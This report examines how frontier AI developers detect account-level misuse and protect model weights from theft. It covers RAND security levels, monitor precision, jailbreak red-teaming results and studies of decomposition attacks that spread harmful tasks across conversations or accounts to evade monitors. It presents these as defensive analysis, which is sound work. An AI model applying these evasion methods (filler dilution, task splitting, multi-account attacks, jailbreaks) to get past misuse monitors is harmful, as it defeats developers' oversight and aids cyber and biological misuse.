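# Actor-level enforcement and detection of model-weight theft at frontier AI developers

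## What do these two controls protect, and from whom?

Developers of the most capable AI models try to control how people use a model and who holds a copy of it. To control use, they rely heavily on accounts. Actor-level enforcement means adding up signs of misuse over time from one account or several linked accounts, then warning, restricting or banning the actor (the person or group behind them). To control copying, developers use network isolation, which limits which machines can connect to each other and to the internet, and exfiltration detection, which looks for data leaving the company's systems without permission. The two controls belong together because account rules bind only people who use the developer's own service, not those who run a stolen copy elsewhere.

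A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts to make the output useful. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. The larger of the two models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion weights, stored in a 60.8 GiB file. Training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 240 years on a single chip, but the finished model runs on one chip with 80 GB of memory. The most capable models are larger, and *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, puts their storage size in the terabytes.

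Most users never access that file. They open an account with the developer, which ties their activity to a login and often to a means of payment, and they type prompts into an app. Businesses more often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send prompts and receive answers automatically, sometimes on behalf of thousands of end users the developer does not know. In both cases, machines called inference servers hold the weights and generate the answers. These servers are hard to defend because they contain the asset a thief wants and must exchange large volumes of data with the outside world all day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single compromised server can be enough to lose the weights.

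### Two routes to harm

Someone who wants to do harm with a model can use the developer's service. An account holder might ask for help writing malware or stealing passwords, either openly or behind a cover story. Every prompt and answer passes through the developer's machines, so the developer has a chance to refuse, keep a record and close the account. A rival company can also use the service to collect answers in bulk and train its own model on them, which is known as a distillation campaign. The rival gets some of the model's abilities that way, but not its weights.

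The other route is to take the weights and run the model elsewhere. RAND focused on weights, rather than training data or source code, because it judged that a thief who has them needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture to use them. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. By comparison, it cites training costs of a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two models of that period. A thief might be able to work out the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, from the weights themselves.

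Theft is also hard to undo. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. After such a leak, the developer can improve security for its next model but cannot recover the copies already taken.

### The layers around one model

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how one developer has tried to cover both routes. A system card reports on a model's tests and safeguards at release. GPT-5.3-Codex is a coding model, and the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, meaning that it might remove existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks at scale. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but took the precaution because it could not rule this out. Much of the difficulty is that cybersecurity skills are dual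 use, meaning that an intruder needs the same skills that help a network's owner find and close holes.

OpenAI's safeguards come in five layers:

- Safety training teaches the model to help with dual-use work but to refuse, or answer only in part, when a user asks for unauthorised and destructive action against someone else's systems.
- A conversation monitor, which is a chain of automated classifiers, checks prompts, answers and the model's use of tools for dangerous content.
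- Actor-level enforcement adds up the risk from each account over time, with strikes and expert review before the heavier penalties.
- Trust-based access requires people who make frequent use of high-risk dual-use functions to verify their identity if they want to keep them.
- Security controls protect the weights through access restrictions, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, and monitoring.

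OpenAI reports these layers in very uneven detail. It gives test scores for the monitor, along with the hours of attack testing and the number of successful attacks. It covers the security of the weights in a single general paragraph with no measurements. That paragraph refers to the weights behind ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, so it looks like text carried over from an older card. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a precise description of the defences would help a thief, but outside readers have much better evidence about the first four layers than about the fifth.

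### Why the account controls depend on the weights

Three of the first four layers exist only on the developer's side. A ban closes an account on the developer's servers, a strike counts towards a ban, and a monitor can classify only the traffic that passes through it. None of these constrains someone running a stolen copy in a private data centre. Safety training, the remaining layer, stays with a stolen copy because it changes the weights, but it is easy to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed the techniques meant to make downloadable models resist misuse.

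Models whose weights are published deliberately already show what this loss of control looks like. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it acknowledged that determined attackers could train away the refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add safeguards or withdraw access. A thief would be in the same position as those attackers. However, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version for harmful uses in biology and cybersecurity to see how dangerous it could become, and it released the model only after concluding that even this version fell short of its "High" threshold. A developer that keeps a model's weights private may have approved the model on the assumption that its other safeguards would stay in place.

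Testers of GPT-5.3-Codex spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that defeat the monitor across a range of harmful requests, and found six that worked completely. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that such tricks are hard to discover, that users who succeed with one still face detection and enforcement, and that it can fix the weaknesses that come to light. This argument is sensible for a model on OpenAI's own servers, but every part of it fails for a stolen copy, because whoever holds the copy can switch off the monitor and doesn't need a jailbreak.

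Weight security also depends to some extent on account controls, because an ordinary account can be a starting point for an attack on the weights. RAND's list of ways to steal a model includes prompts that cause the server to run an attacker's code, and methods that reconstruct a model from large numbers of its answers. Its recommended defences therefore include blocking suspicious queries and capping how many answers one set of login credentials can obtain, both of which are account controls.

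How much a theft matters depends on which models are already public. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model once it is public, and the same reasoning partly applies to models that are no better than a public one. OpenAI relied on this reasoning for gpt-oss, because on most of its biology tests at least one existing open model came close to the version OpenAI had deliberately trained for harm. The case for strict weight security is therefore strongest for models that are well ahead of any public model, and it weakens for any given model as public ones catch up.

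### The attackers

A lone malicious user normally has access only to the service. Such users are numerous and mostly unskilled, and a refusal or a ban may well stop them. Criminal groups can open many accounts, share ways around the safeguards, and also attempt a break-in. Rival firms may want a model's answers, as in a distillation campaign, or may use industrial espionage to get the weights. Insiders start with legitimate access, so an engineer who already works with the weights doesn't need to break in from outside. States can do all of this at once, and can also carry out physical operations, bribe people, intercept communications and keep trying for years.

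To compare defences against such different people, RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the resources behind them and defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research know-how, keeps the same classes and definitions but uses WSL (weight security level) for the scale that applies to weights.

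| Level | Whom it should stop | Rough upper limit of one such operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Most professionals looking for an easy opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but real access |
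| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades |

The definitions are worded cautiously, especially at the top level. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024, RAND thought no developer could yet reach SL5. More recently, security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three of a five-level scale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (December 2026).

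Insiders and crime syndicates share a level because RAND judged that defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. A company can therefore meet SL2 in full and still lack adequate protection against a dishonest employee. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

Stopping "most" operations may also offer less protection than it seems to, because the leading states can each mount SL4-class operations more than 100 times a year. Suppose, for illustration, that a defence stops 98% of attempts and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. No state would aim all its operations at one company, and attempts on the same target are not independent in practice, but a developer that expects repeated attacks needs to stop a much larger share of them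 than "most" suggests.

The scale is based more on judgement than on measurement. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also left misuse through legitimate APIs outside its scope, so a developer's security level covers its protection against theft but not how well its account bans work.

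### How to read a detector's score

Both controls depend on detectors, which look for dangerous prompts or for weights leaving the developer's systems. Every detector misses some harmful items and flags some harmless ones. Three figures describe its performance. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

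Take 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor flags 90 of the harmful ones and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 2%, which sounds like a good monitor. But it has raised 288 flags and only 90 of them are right, so its precision is 31%. Now suppose that only 10 of the 10,000 conversations are harmful and that the monitor is exactly as good as before. It flags 9 harmful conversations and about 200 harmless ones, and precision drops to about 4%. In general, if *p* is the share of harmful items, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

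precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, as one would hope it is among a developer's customers, even a small *f* swamps the result.

A developer can trade missed threats for false alarms, or the reverse, by changing how suspicious an item must look before the monitor flags it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, says high recall leads to more refusals of harmless requests and slower service. OpenAI chose high recall for GPT-5.3-Codex and accepted the drawbacks. On a test set of deliberately difficult prompts, its monitor caught 77.8% of the dangerous ones with a precision of 37.1%, so nearly two in three flags were false alarms. Precision on real traffic could be better, because most real prompts are easier to judge, or worse, because far fewer of them are harmful. OpenAI lists the false alarms among its remaining risks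 because they add to the work of automated and human review and can delay the discovery of someone dangerous.

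## Why judge an account rather than each request?

A single flag is weak evidence that a user is doing something wrong. When most flags are false alarms, as they were on OpenAI's difficult test prompts, a developer that banned users at the first flag would mostly ban the wrong people. Under actor-level enforcement, the developer therefore waits to see whether the same account is flagged again.

A network administrator and an intruder may both ask for a script that lists the machines on a network, so even a correct flag on a dual-use request may reveal little about intent. OpenAI sorts cybersecurity requests into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions, and acknowledges that experts using these categories may still disagree about edge cases. Its rules allow it to act against high-risk dual-use work when there are signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation towards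 harm. One request cannot show a pattern, so OpenAI can detect escalation only if it keeps some record of what each account has done.

Serious attacks also take many requests. The threat model behind GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards concerns sustained operations, such as espionage or large-scale disruption, and OpenAI concluded that this kind of risk is "best assessed in terms of operations or campaigns, rather than discrete actions". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers later models, estimates that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes "dozens to hundreds of iterated turns". For biological weapons, OpenAI hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting help, and that frequent refusals or bans would therefore hinder them.

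A long campaign gives even a weak monitor many chances to catch an attacker. If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of catching each harmful step, the chance that it misses all of 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Real misses are probably not independent, because a trick that fools the monitor once may well fool it again. OpenAI argues that the effort an attack takes rises steeply if every turn needs a new jailbreak. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, including some that lasted through long tasks such as developing an exploit. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it heard about, and the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

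### What adding up flags achieves

An invented example shows what a developer gains by counting flags per account. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of a misuser's requests and 0.5% of an ordinary user's. Each user sends 200 requests, and five flags trigger a review of the account. The misuser can then expect 10 flags and the ordinary user 1. If flags arrive independently, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. With λ expected flags, the chance of five or more is

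1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24).

| Account (invented figures) | Expected flags | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Misuser, 200 requests | 10 | 97% |
| Ordinary user, 200 requests | 1 | 0.37% |
| One of 20 accounts sharing a misuser's 200 requests | 0.5 | 0.02% |

Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to misusers. Reviewers would receive about 97 of them along with some 3,700 ordinary accounts, so roughly one reviewed account in 39 would belong to a misuser. The proportion is much lower for individual flags. The monitor would raise about a million, of which about 1,000, or one in a thousand, would fall on misusers' requests. If a single flag were enough to trigger a review, 63% of ordinary users would be reviewed.

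The number of false cases depends heavily on the threshold. If the developer required seven flags instead of five, it would still catch 87 of the 100 misusers, and the false cases would drop to about 83.

These results look so good partly because the example assumes that all ordinary users draw flags at the same rate, when some draw more than others. A security professional who tests clients' networks for a living may draw flags as often as a misuser does, and would then have the same 97% chance of a review. In an extreme case, the average rate stays at 0.5% but a tenth of ordinary users draw all the flags, at a rate of 5% each. False cases then rise from 3,700 to about 97,000, and a threshold of seven barely helps. Flags also come in bursts, so an afternoon spent on one suspicious-looking file can produce five flags that amount to one piece of evidence.

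The last row of the table shows a different weakness. If the misuser spreads the same 200 requests over 20 accounts, each account averages half a flag, and the chance that any of them reaches five flags is about a third of 1%, no higher than for one ordinary user. Almost all the benefit of counting per account therefore depends on knowing which accounts share an owner.

### Harm in harmless-looking parts

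The example also assumed that 5% of a misuser's requests look suspicious. A careful misuser can try to lower that share by splitting a harmful task into parts that each look innocent and combining the answers elsewhere. OpenAI calls this "mosaic decomposition" and lists it as an under-studied remaining risk.

One threat report described a real case in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each step of recruitment, for instance to draft cover letters and answer interview questions. Many honest applicants ask for the same help. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) uses the case to argue that a developer has to look at sequences of requests, because the individual requests contain nothing to refuse.

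*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), an early experiment, measured how much an attacker can gain this way by pairing a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that mostly complies. The capable model did the difficult, harmless part of a task, and the weaker model did the easy, harmful part. In one test, the models had to write programs with a deliberately planted security hole, using 100 programming problems with three possible holes each. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of cases, while each managed about 3% or less alone. GPT-4 judged the results. The gain was smaller for weak models that were already fairly good at the task. The capable model never produced anything harmful, so making it better at refusing harmful requests would not have helped.

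The 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues used harder questions. They started with 4,800 machine-written candidates and kept a question only if strong models without strict safeguards agreed on the answer, a safety-trained model refused it, and weak models got it wrong. This left fifty multiple-choice questions on biology and some on cybersecurity. Asked directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the biology questions correctly because it refused nearly all of them. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%. A small model that split up the questions and combined GPT-5's answers to the parts got 50.6% right. For models that refuse less, ordinary jailbreaks often worked about as well, so splitting seems most useful against models with the strictest refusals.

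Starting a new conversation for each part helps the attacker further. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models two tasks, a phishing kit and a petrol bomb, with the parts of each task presented in three ways: all in one prompt, spread over one conversation, or spread over separate conversations. They ran each combination 20 times, for 1,080 runs in total, and counted a run as successful if it obtained at least half of the components on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% with one prompt, 26% with one conversation and 37.4% with separate conversations. The effect varied widely between models, and splitting made no meaningful difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

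### Detectors that read more than one request

The simplest remedy is to let the monitor read the whole conversation. Chen and colleagues proposed such a "sequential" monitor in 2025, along with a collection of split tasks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reused those tasks in a set of about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents, models that use software tools to do a job in many steps. Each monitor could flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. A monitor that judged one message at a time caught 78% of the split tasks, and one that read everything so far caught 96%.

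The timing of the flags was much worse. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it completed the harmful goal. The monitor that read everything gave a well-timed flag in 17% of harmful transcripts, and the best alternative did so in 50%. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A developer that wants to block a particular action would count these as errors. An early flag could be a useful warning to a developer that keeps a record of each account, although innocent users take many of the same preparatory steps.

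A refused request is still evidence of what the user wanted. On most of the models that Pramod and colleagues used as monitors, the better-performing designs flagged 28–48% of transcripts in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues scored these flags as false alarms because no harm followed. Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on whether the developer is judging the agent's response or the user.

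To follow a user across conversations, a monitor must store some of the user's past prompts. Keeping only the most recent ones fails, because an attacker can push the revealing prompts out with harmless filler. In their 2025 study, Brown and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, from histories of 10 to 400, and had a classifier evaluate them together. They scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). For Llama Guard, a Meta safety classifier that they had trained further on such attacks, judging users instead of single prompts raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79. For Llama 3 70B, a larger general model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Enough filler still increased false alarms for every classifier they tried.

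Isak and Dressman propose recording what a user has obtained, regardless of the user's stated reason for wanting it. Their detector checks each conversation against expert-written lists of the components of each kind of attack, and adds any components it finds to a running inventory for that user. It flags the user once the inventory covers a set share of the components of any one attack. Filler doesn't change the inventory, which deals with the dilution problem. However, the method requires each attack's components to be listed in advance and assumes that the attacker uses only one account.

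Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dropped that last assumption. They first built an attack in which one model held the full goal of a hacking exercise and handed out narrow, ordinary-looking jobs to agents on separate accounts. A standard monitor caught it only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. Their own monitor works in stages:

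1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system groups the request with earlier ones of similar meaning, whichever accounts they came from.
3. When a request looks suspicious, or its group has gathered enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most telling ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

For about 99% of traffic, the extra steps add almost no delay.

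Brown and colleagues tested the new monitor by hiding attacks in harmless traffic, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81–87% of attacks while refusing something in 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75% at a similar false-positive rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard monitor 55%, each with a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. This is a modest improvement, and Brown and colleagues report that it shrinks as the harmless traffic grows very large. On real services, the share of harmful traffic is probably much lower than one in a hundred. If a service had a million harmless conversations a day, a rate of 1.5% would mean mistaken refusals in 15,000 of them.

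Six testers with full knowledge of the system then spent two months attacking successive versions of it, using 1,159 user IDs. They found that varying the wording could scatter one attack over several groups and delay its discovery, which led to design changes. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing a jailbreak try variants of it across conversations and accounts. Even a jailbreak that eventually gets past a request filter may therefore leave a trail of failed attempts.

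Similar wording is only a clue to common ownership, however, and any monitor is limited in what it can infer from requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this by comparing two cases. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful task. The accounts could all belong to one person who combines the answers, or they could belong to three strangers. If the developer's records are identical in both cases, any rule based on those records must treat the two cases alike.

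The developer has an advantage in one case, when ordinary users return under accounts it recognises and the attacker's requests come from new accounts, because it can then treat new accounts as suspicious. But Sun and colleagues show that this advantage disappears once attackers can retry and learn from what gets through. They tested ten defences on 91 tasks, with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work, and allowed each defence to block at most 1% of the harmless requests. Every defence either exceeded that limit or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and all of them by the second.

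Each task needs about four pieces. If a developer can't tell an attacker's requests from innocent ones and may block only 1% of the innocent ones, it will also block about 1% of the attacker's. The attacker then has about a 96% chance (0.99⁴) of getting all four pieces, even without retrying. To do better, the developer needs information or obstacles from outside the requests. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable links between identities, a cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers.

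### Costs of tracking, and harm from a single answer

Account tracking requires the developer to keep what people type, whereas a filter that judges each request separately can discard the text as soon as it has decided. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching users' past queries for ones that serve the same hidden goal. It acknowledges that this means storing and searching sensitive histories, with open questions about consent, how long to keep the data and who may read it. It presents its method as an aid to monitoring and triage, not as a complete defence.

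Tracking is also slow. The misuser in the invented example reaches a fifth flag after about 100 requests on average, so half the campaign is over before a review begins. If the campaign involves stealing data, a later ban does not recover the data.

The penalties are also imprecise. A mistaken block denies a user one answer, but a mistaken ban also ends all of that person's harmless use of the model. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a relatively coarse-grained tool" and expects its monitoring to flag valuable defensive work.

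None of this counting helps if one answer is enough to cause a catastrophe, because the account may have no history and the user keeps the answer whatever happens to the account. OpenAI says it worries less about a single response getting past one layer of defence because it judges that attackers need many responses, but it still blocks dangerous answers in real time. In the two larger GPT-5.6 models, classifiers monitor the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while it writes. If these suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the output until a separate check determines whether to stop it.

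A detector of this type can be both fast and fairly accurate. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on more than a million labelled pieces of agents' work. It caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. In one test, the detector slowed the service's output by only 0.6%. A 5% false-alarm rate may be tolerable if a flag only pauses an answer for a second check, but it is far too high if every flag counts towards a ban.

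## How do flagged requests lead to action against an account?

A ban needs stronger evidence than a single flag, so the process OpenAI published for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 puts several checks between the two. Suppose someone asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to break into a company's mail server and copy the messages, with no sign that the company has given permission.

A fast classifier first checks only whether a message is about cybersecurity. If it decides the message is not, the system doesn't check further for hacking. The classifier should easily recognize a request to break into a server as cybersecurity, and the system then sends the request to a slower reasoning monitor. This monitor is a language model that reads prompts, tool calls and answers, and sorts them into OpenAI's categories of low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions. Copying data from someone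 else's server is a harmful action, so the system can block the request or the answer.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for Codex users from the same period, describes a milder response than blocking. The system sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at hacking, and recorded the switch in the request logs.

The flag also has a slower effect. According to OpenAI, a flagged session triggers deeper automated analysis, and a person reviews certain high-risk cases. The analysis covers the account's activity as a whole. A reviewer might take the mail-server request for a student's clumsy question if it were the only one of its kind, but it would look like part of a campaign if the account had spent the week asking about other companies' servers. Many cases end here. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, which mainly concerns violence, says that OpenAI can dismiss flagged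 cases or give them low priority if they turn out to be low-risk or to break no rule.

OpenAI can respond by warning the user, withdrawing access to the most advanced hacking-related capabilities, suspending the account or banning it. OpenAI tells users that a warning alone does not restrict an account, that a suspension limits access temporarily, and that a closure is permanent unless a review reverses it. Some warnings come with a deadline, and OpenAI may close the account if the problem continues past it.

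### Strikes, intent and potential harm

A strike is normally a recorded violation that makes the next penalty heavier. In describing its process, OpenAI doesn't say how many strikes lead to a ban or how long a strike stays on the record, only that thresholds differ between products and will keep changing. Secrecy makes the thresholds harder to evade, since someone misusing the product could stop after four strikes if they knew that the fifth led to a review. But it also means an honest user who receives a warning can't tell how close they are to losing the account.

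For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI weighed the real-world harm an account's activity could cause and the user's apparent intent. How much intent matters depends on the category of activity. OpenAI bans malicious activity, such as stealing passwords from someone else's system, on all its products. For high-risk dual-use work, it looks for the signs of malice or escalation described earlier. OpenAI's earlier outline of the approach, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), also lists legal requirements, severity and repeat behaviour among the factors.

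Intent is hard to judge from a transcript, because a professional tester may differ from a thief only in having a contract, which is not in the data the monitor receives. OpenAI does not accept labels such as "testing" or "research" as an excuse for activity that harms others or exceeds the user's authorisation. But honest testers use those labels too, which is one reason for the trusted-access programme.

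Later descriptions rely more on behaviour. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's examples of escalation include repeated attempts to chain exploits or to search for vulnerabilities at scale and, in biology, repeated attempts to get practical help that its policy forbids. Repetition is easier to observe than motive, but it is an imperfect substitute because security researchers also often retry legitimate requests that fail.

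### How accurate is the monitor?

OpenAI tested the two stages of the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor on very different material. For the first stage, a topic classifier, it used messages that resembled real traffic, with machine-generated labels. It set the threshold for at least 90% recall, so the classifier could miss up to one in ten cybersecurity messages, and these would not reach the second stage. OpenAI did not report the classifier's precision, but a false alarm does little harm because it only sends the message to the second stage.

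OpenAI built a deliberately hard test for the reasoning monitor. It included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Cybersecurity experts labelled every example by hand. The last column of the table lists the results implied by the published percentages.

| What the monitor read | Recall | Precision | For every 100 dangerous messages in the test |
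|---|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | 78 caught, 22 missed, about 132 permitted messages also flagged |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% | 89 caught, 11 missed, about 280 permitted messages also flagged |

Recall on everyday misuse is probably higher than this, because OpenAI chose some of the examples because they had evaded the monitor before. The false alarms are more worrying for account-level enforcement, since they are likely to accumulate on security professionals' accounts.

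For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the whole system, including the topic classifier, had a recall of 80.6% for cybersecurity and 94.8% for biology. The test again used difficult examples, some from OpenAI's own investigations. These results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the test set was different and the earlier figures covered each stage separately. OpenAI also left out precision this time, so readers can't judge how good the monitor is from the 80.6% alone.

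### Attempts to beat the monitor

OpenAI also paid for two campaigns, totaling 3,526 hours, in which people attacked the reasoning monitor. The testers used earlier models, mostly from the GPT-5.2 family. The monitor blocked anything it classified as high-risk dual use or harmful.

The search for universal jailbreaks took 1,375 of those hours and required testers to find one approach that worked on six forbidden requests. They made 21 submissions. Besides the six complete jailbreaks, 14 worked on at least four of the requests. In the other campaign, testers spent 2,151 hours looking for individual messages that the monitor should have blocked but didn't, and filed 279 reports. OpenAI confirmed 132, counting a miss only if two expert labellers agreed.

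That works out at about 229 hours for each complete jailbreak, which sounds like a serious obstacle. But the average hides large differences in skill. OpenAI noticed that the more skilled groups succeeded faster, while less skilled groups spent longer and found no universal jailbreak at all. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) needed only about ten hours of manual work to develop one. Given up to 200 attempts at each task, it succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests that OpenAI supplied. (That this equals the monitor's recall on prompts is a coincidence.)

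For GPT-5.6, OpenAI automated much of the search for jailbreaks and used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents. It then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of hacking exercises that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the exercises, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded in 10.0% of exercises at first and in none after OpenAI strengthened them. So the blocks can stop most of a long attack even when the jailbreak leaves the model's skills intact. The final 0%, however, applies to an attack that OpenAI already knew about and had worked to stop.

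UK AISI often developed jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, and they appeared to preserve the model's skills. AISI's testers had help that a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of the policy and the monitor's reasoning.

The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, look better. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met its criteria, which cover both how much forbidden help an attack obtains and how much it degrades the model. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them.

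### Does later detection catch the people who get through?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with known jailbreaks partly on the grounds that anyone who used one would still face detection and enforcement. But detection and enforcement depend heavily on the same reasoning monitor that blocks harmful answers. Deeper analysis of a Codex session starts when this monitor flags it. If a jailbreak causes the monitor to classify a harmful answer as permitted, the system neither blocks the answer nor records a flag that could lead to a strike or a review.

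The monitor missed about 22% of the dangerous prompts in OpenAI's hard test. If a second, fully independent check missed the same share, only about 5% would escape both (0.222²). But if the second check covered only the prompts the first one flagged, the full 22% would still escape.

OpenAI tries to keep some of its defences independent. In biology, it trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that they are less likely to fail together. The activation classifiers introduced with GPT-5.6 also give it a source of evidence besides the text. But where OpenAI uses them, concerning conversations still go to the reasoning monitor, so a jailbreak that gets past that monitor may still work.

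The argument is stronger for jailbreaks that often fail. UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.3-Codex needed retries, with a success rate of 77.8% within 200 attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 0.75%, or about 130 failures for each success. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and some of the failures may have been model refusals that the monitor never flagged. Even so, an account with dozens of blocked attempts in an afternoon should stand out. Brown and colleagues' finding that people leave a trail while developing a jailbreak also supports OpenAI's argument.

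Someone who uses a reliable jailbreak that another person developed leaves no trail of experiments and may produce few flags or none. OpenAI needs other information to catch that person. Its sources include threat-intelligence investigations, a bug bounty that pays people who report weaknesses, and, as OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* explains, reports from users and outsiders. These could well catch people the monitor misses, but OpenAI doesn't report how many they catch or how quickly.

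The red-team campaigns measured whether the monitor blocked a message, not how long an account stayed active, so they don't fill this gap. A more useful test would give people with working jailbreaks ordinary accounts, let them pursue a long task, and record how far they got before OpenAI acted. Until OpenAI publishes results from such a test, its argument is convincing for careless or persistent misusers but largely untested for those whose jailbreak works the first time.

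### Rules for customers who build on the API

Enforcement is more complicated when the account belongs to a business with its own users. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers API models that OpenAI rates "High" or "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under these checks, a business may temporarily lose access to a model if suspicious activity in its traffic passes certain thresholds, and its requests then return an error.

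If a business does not attach a safety identifier to each end user, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation, so one customer's misuse could interrupt the service for all the others. If the business does attach identifiers, OpenAI can cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. The loss of access appears to last seven days, since OpenAI invites customers to contact support if they need access back before "the 7-day period ends".

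A different kind of seven-day period applies to biology and chemistry. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests receives errors and a warning email. It then has a stated time, usually seven days, to fix the problem. If the requests continue after that, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5.

| | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry |
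|---|---|---|
| What seven days refers to | How long the loss of access appears to last | The usual time a business has to stop the requests after a warning |
| Action against one end user | Temporary loss of access, after human review and warnings | Delayed answers at first; a block on the identifier for a high-confidence violation |
| Reversal | Support can restore access early | OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier |

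OpenAI's permanent block on an identifier is surprisingly harsh, because the judgement behind it could be wrong and an honest user may stay blocked. A determined user can escape the block fairly easily if the business lets them open another account under a new name, which OpenAI asks businesses to prevent.

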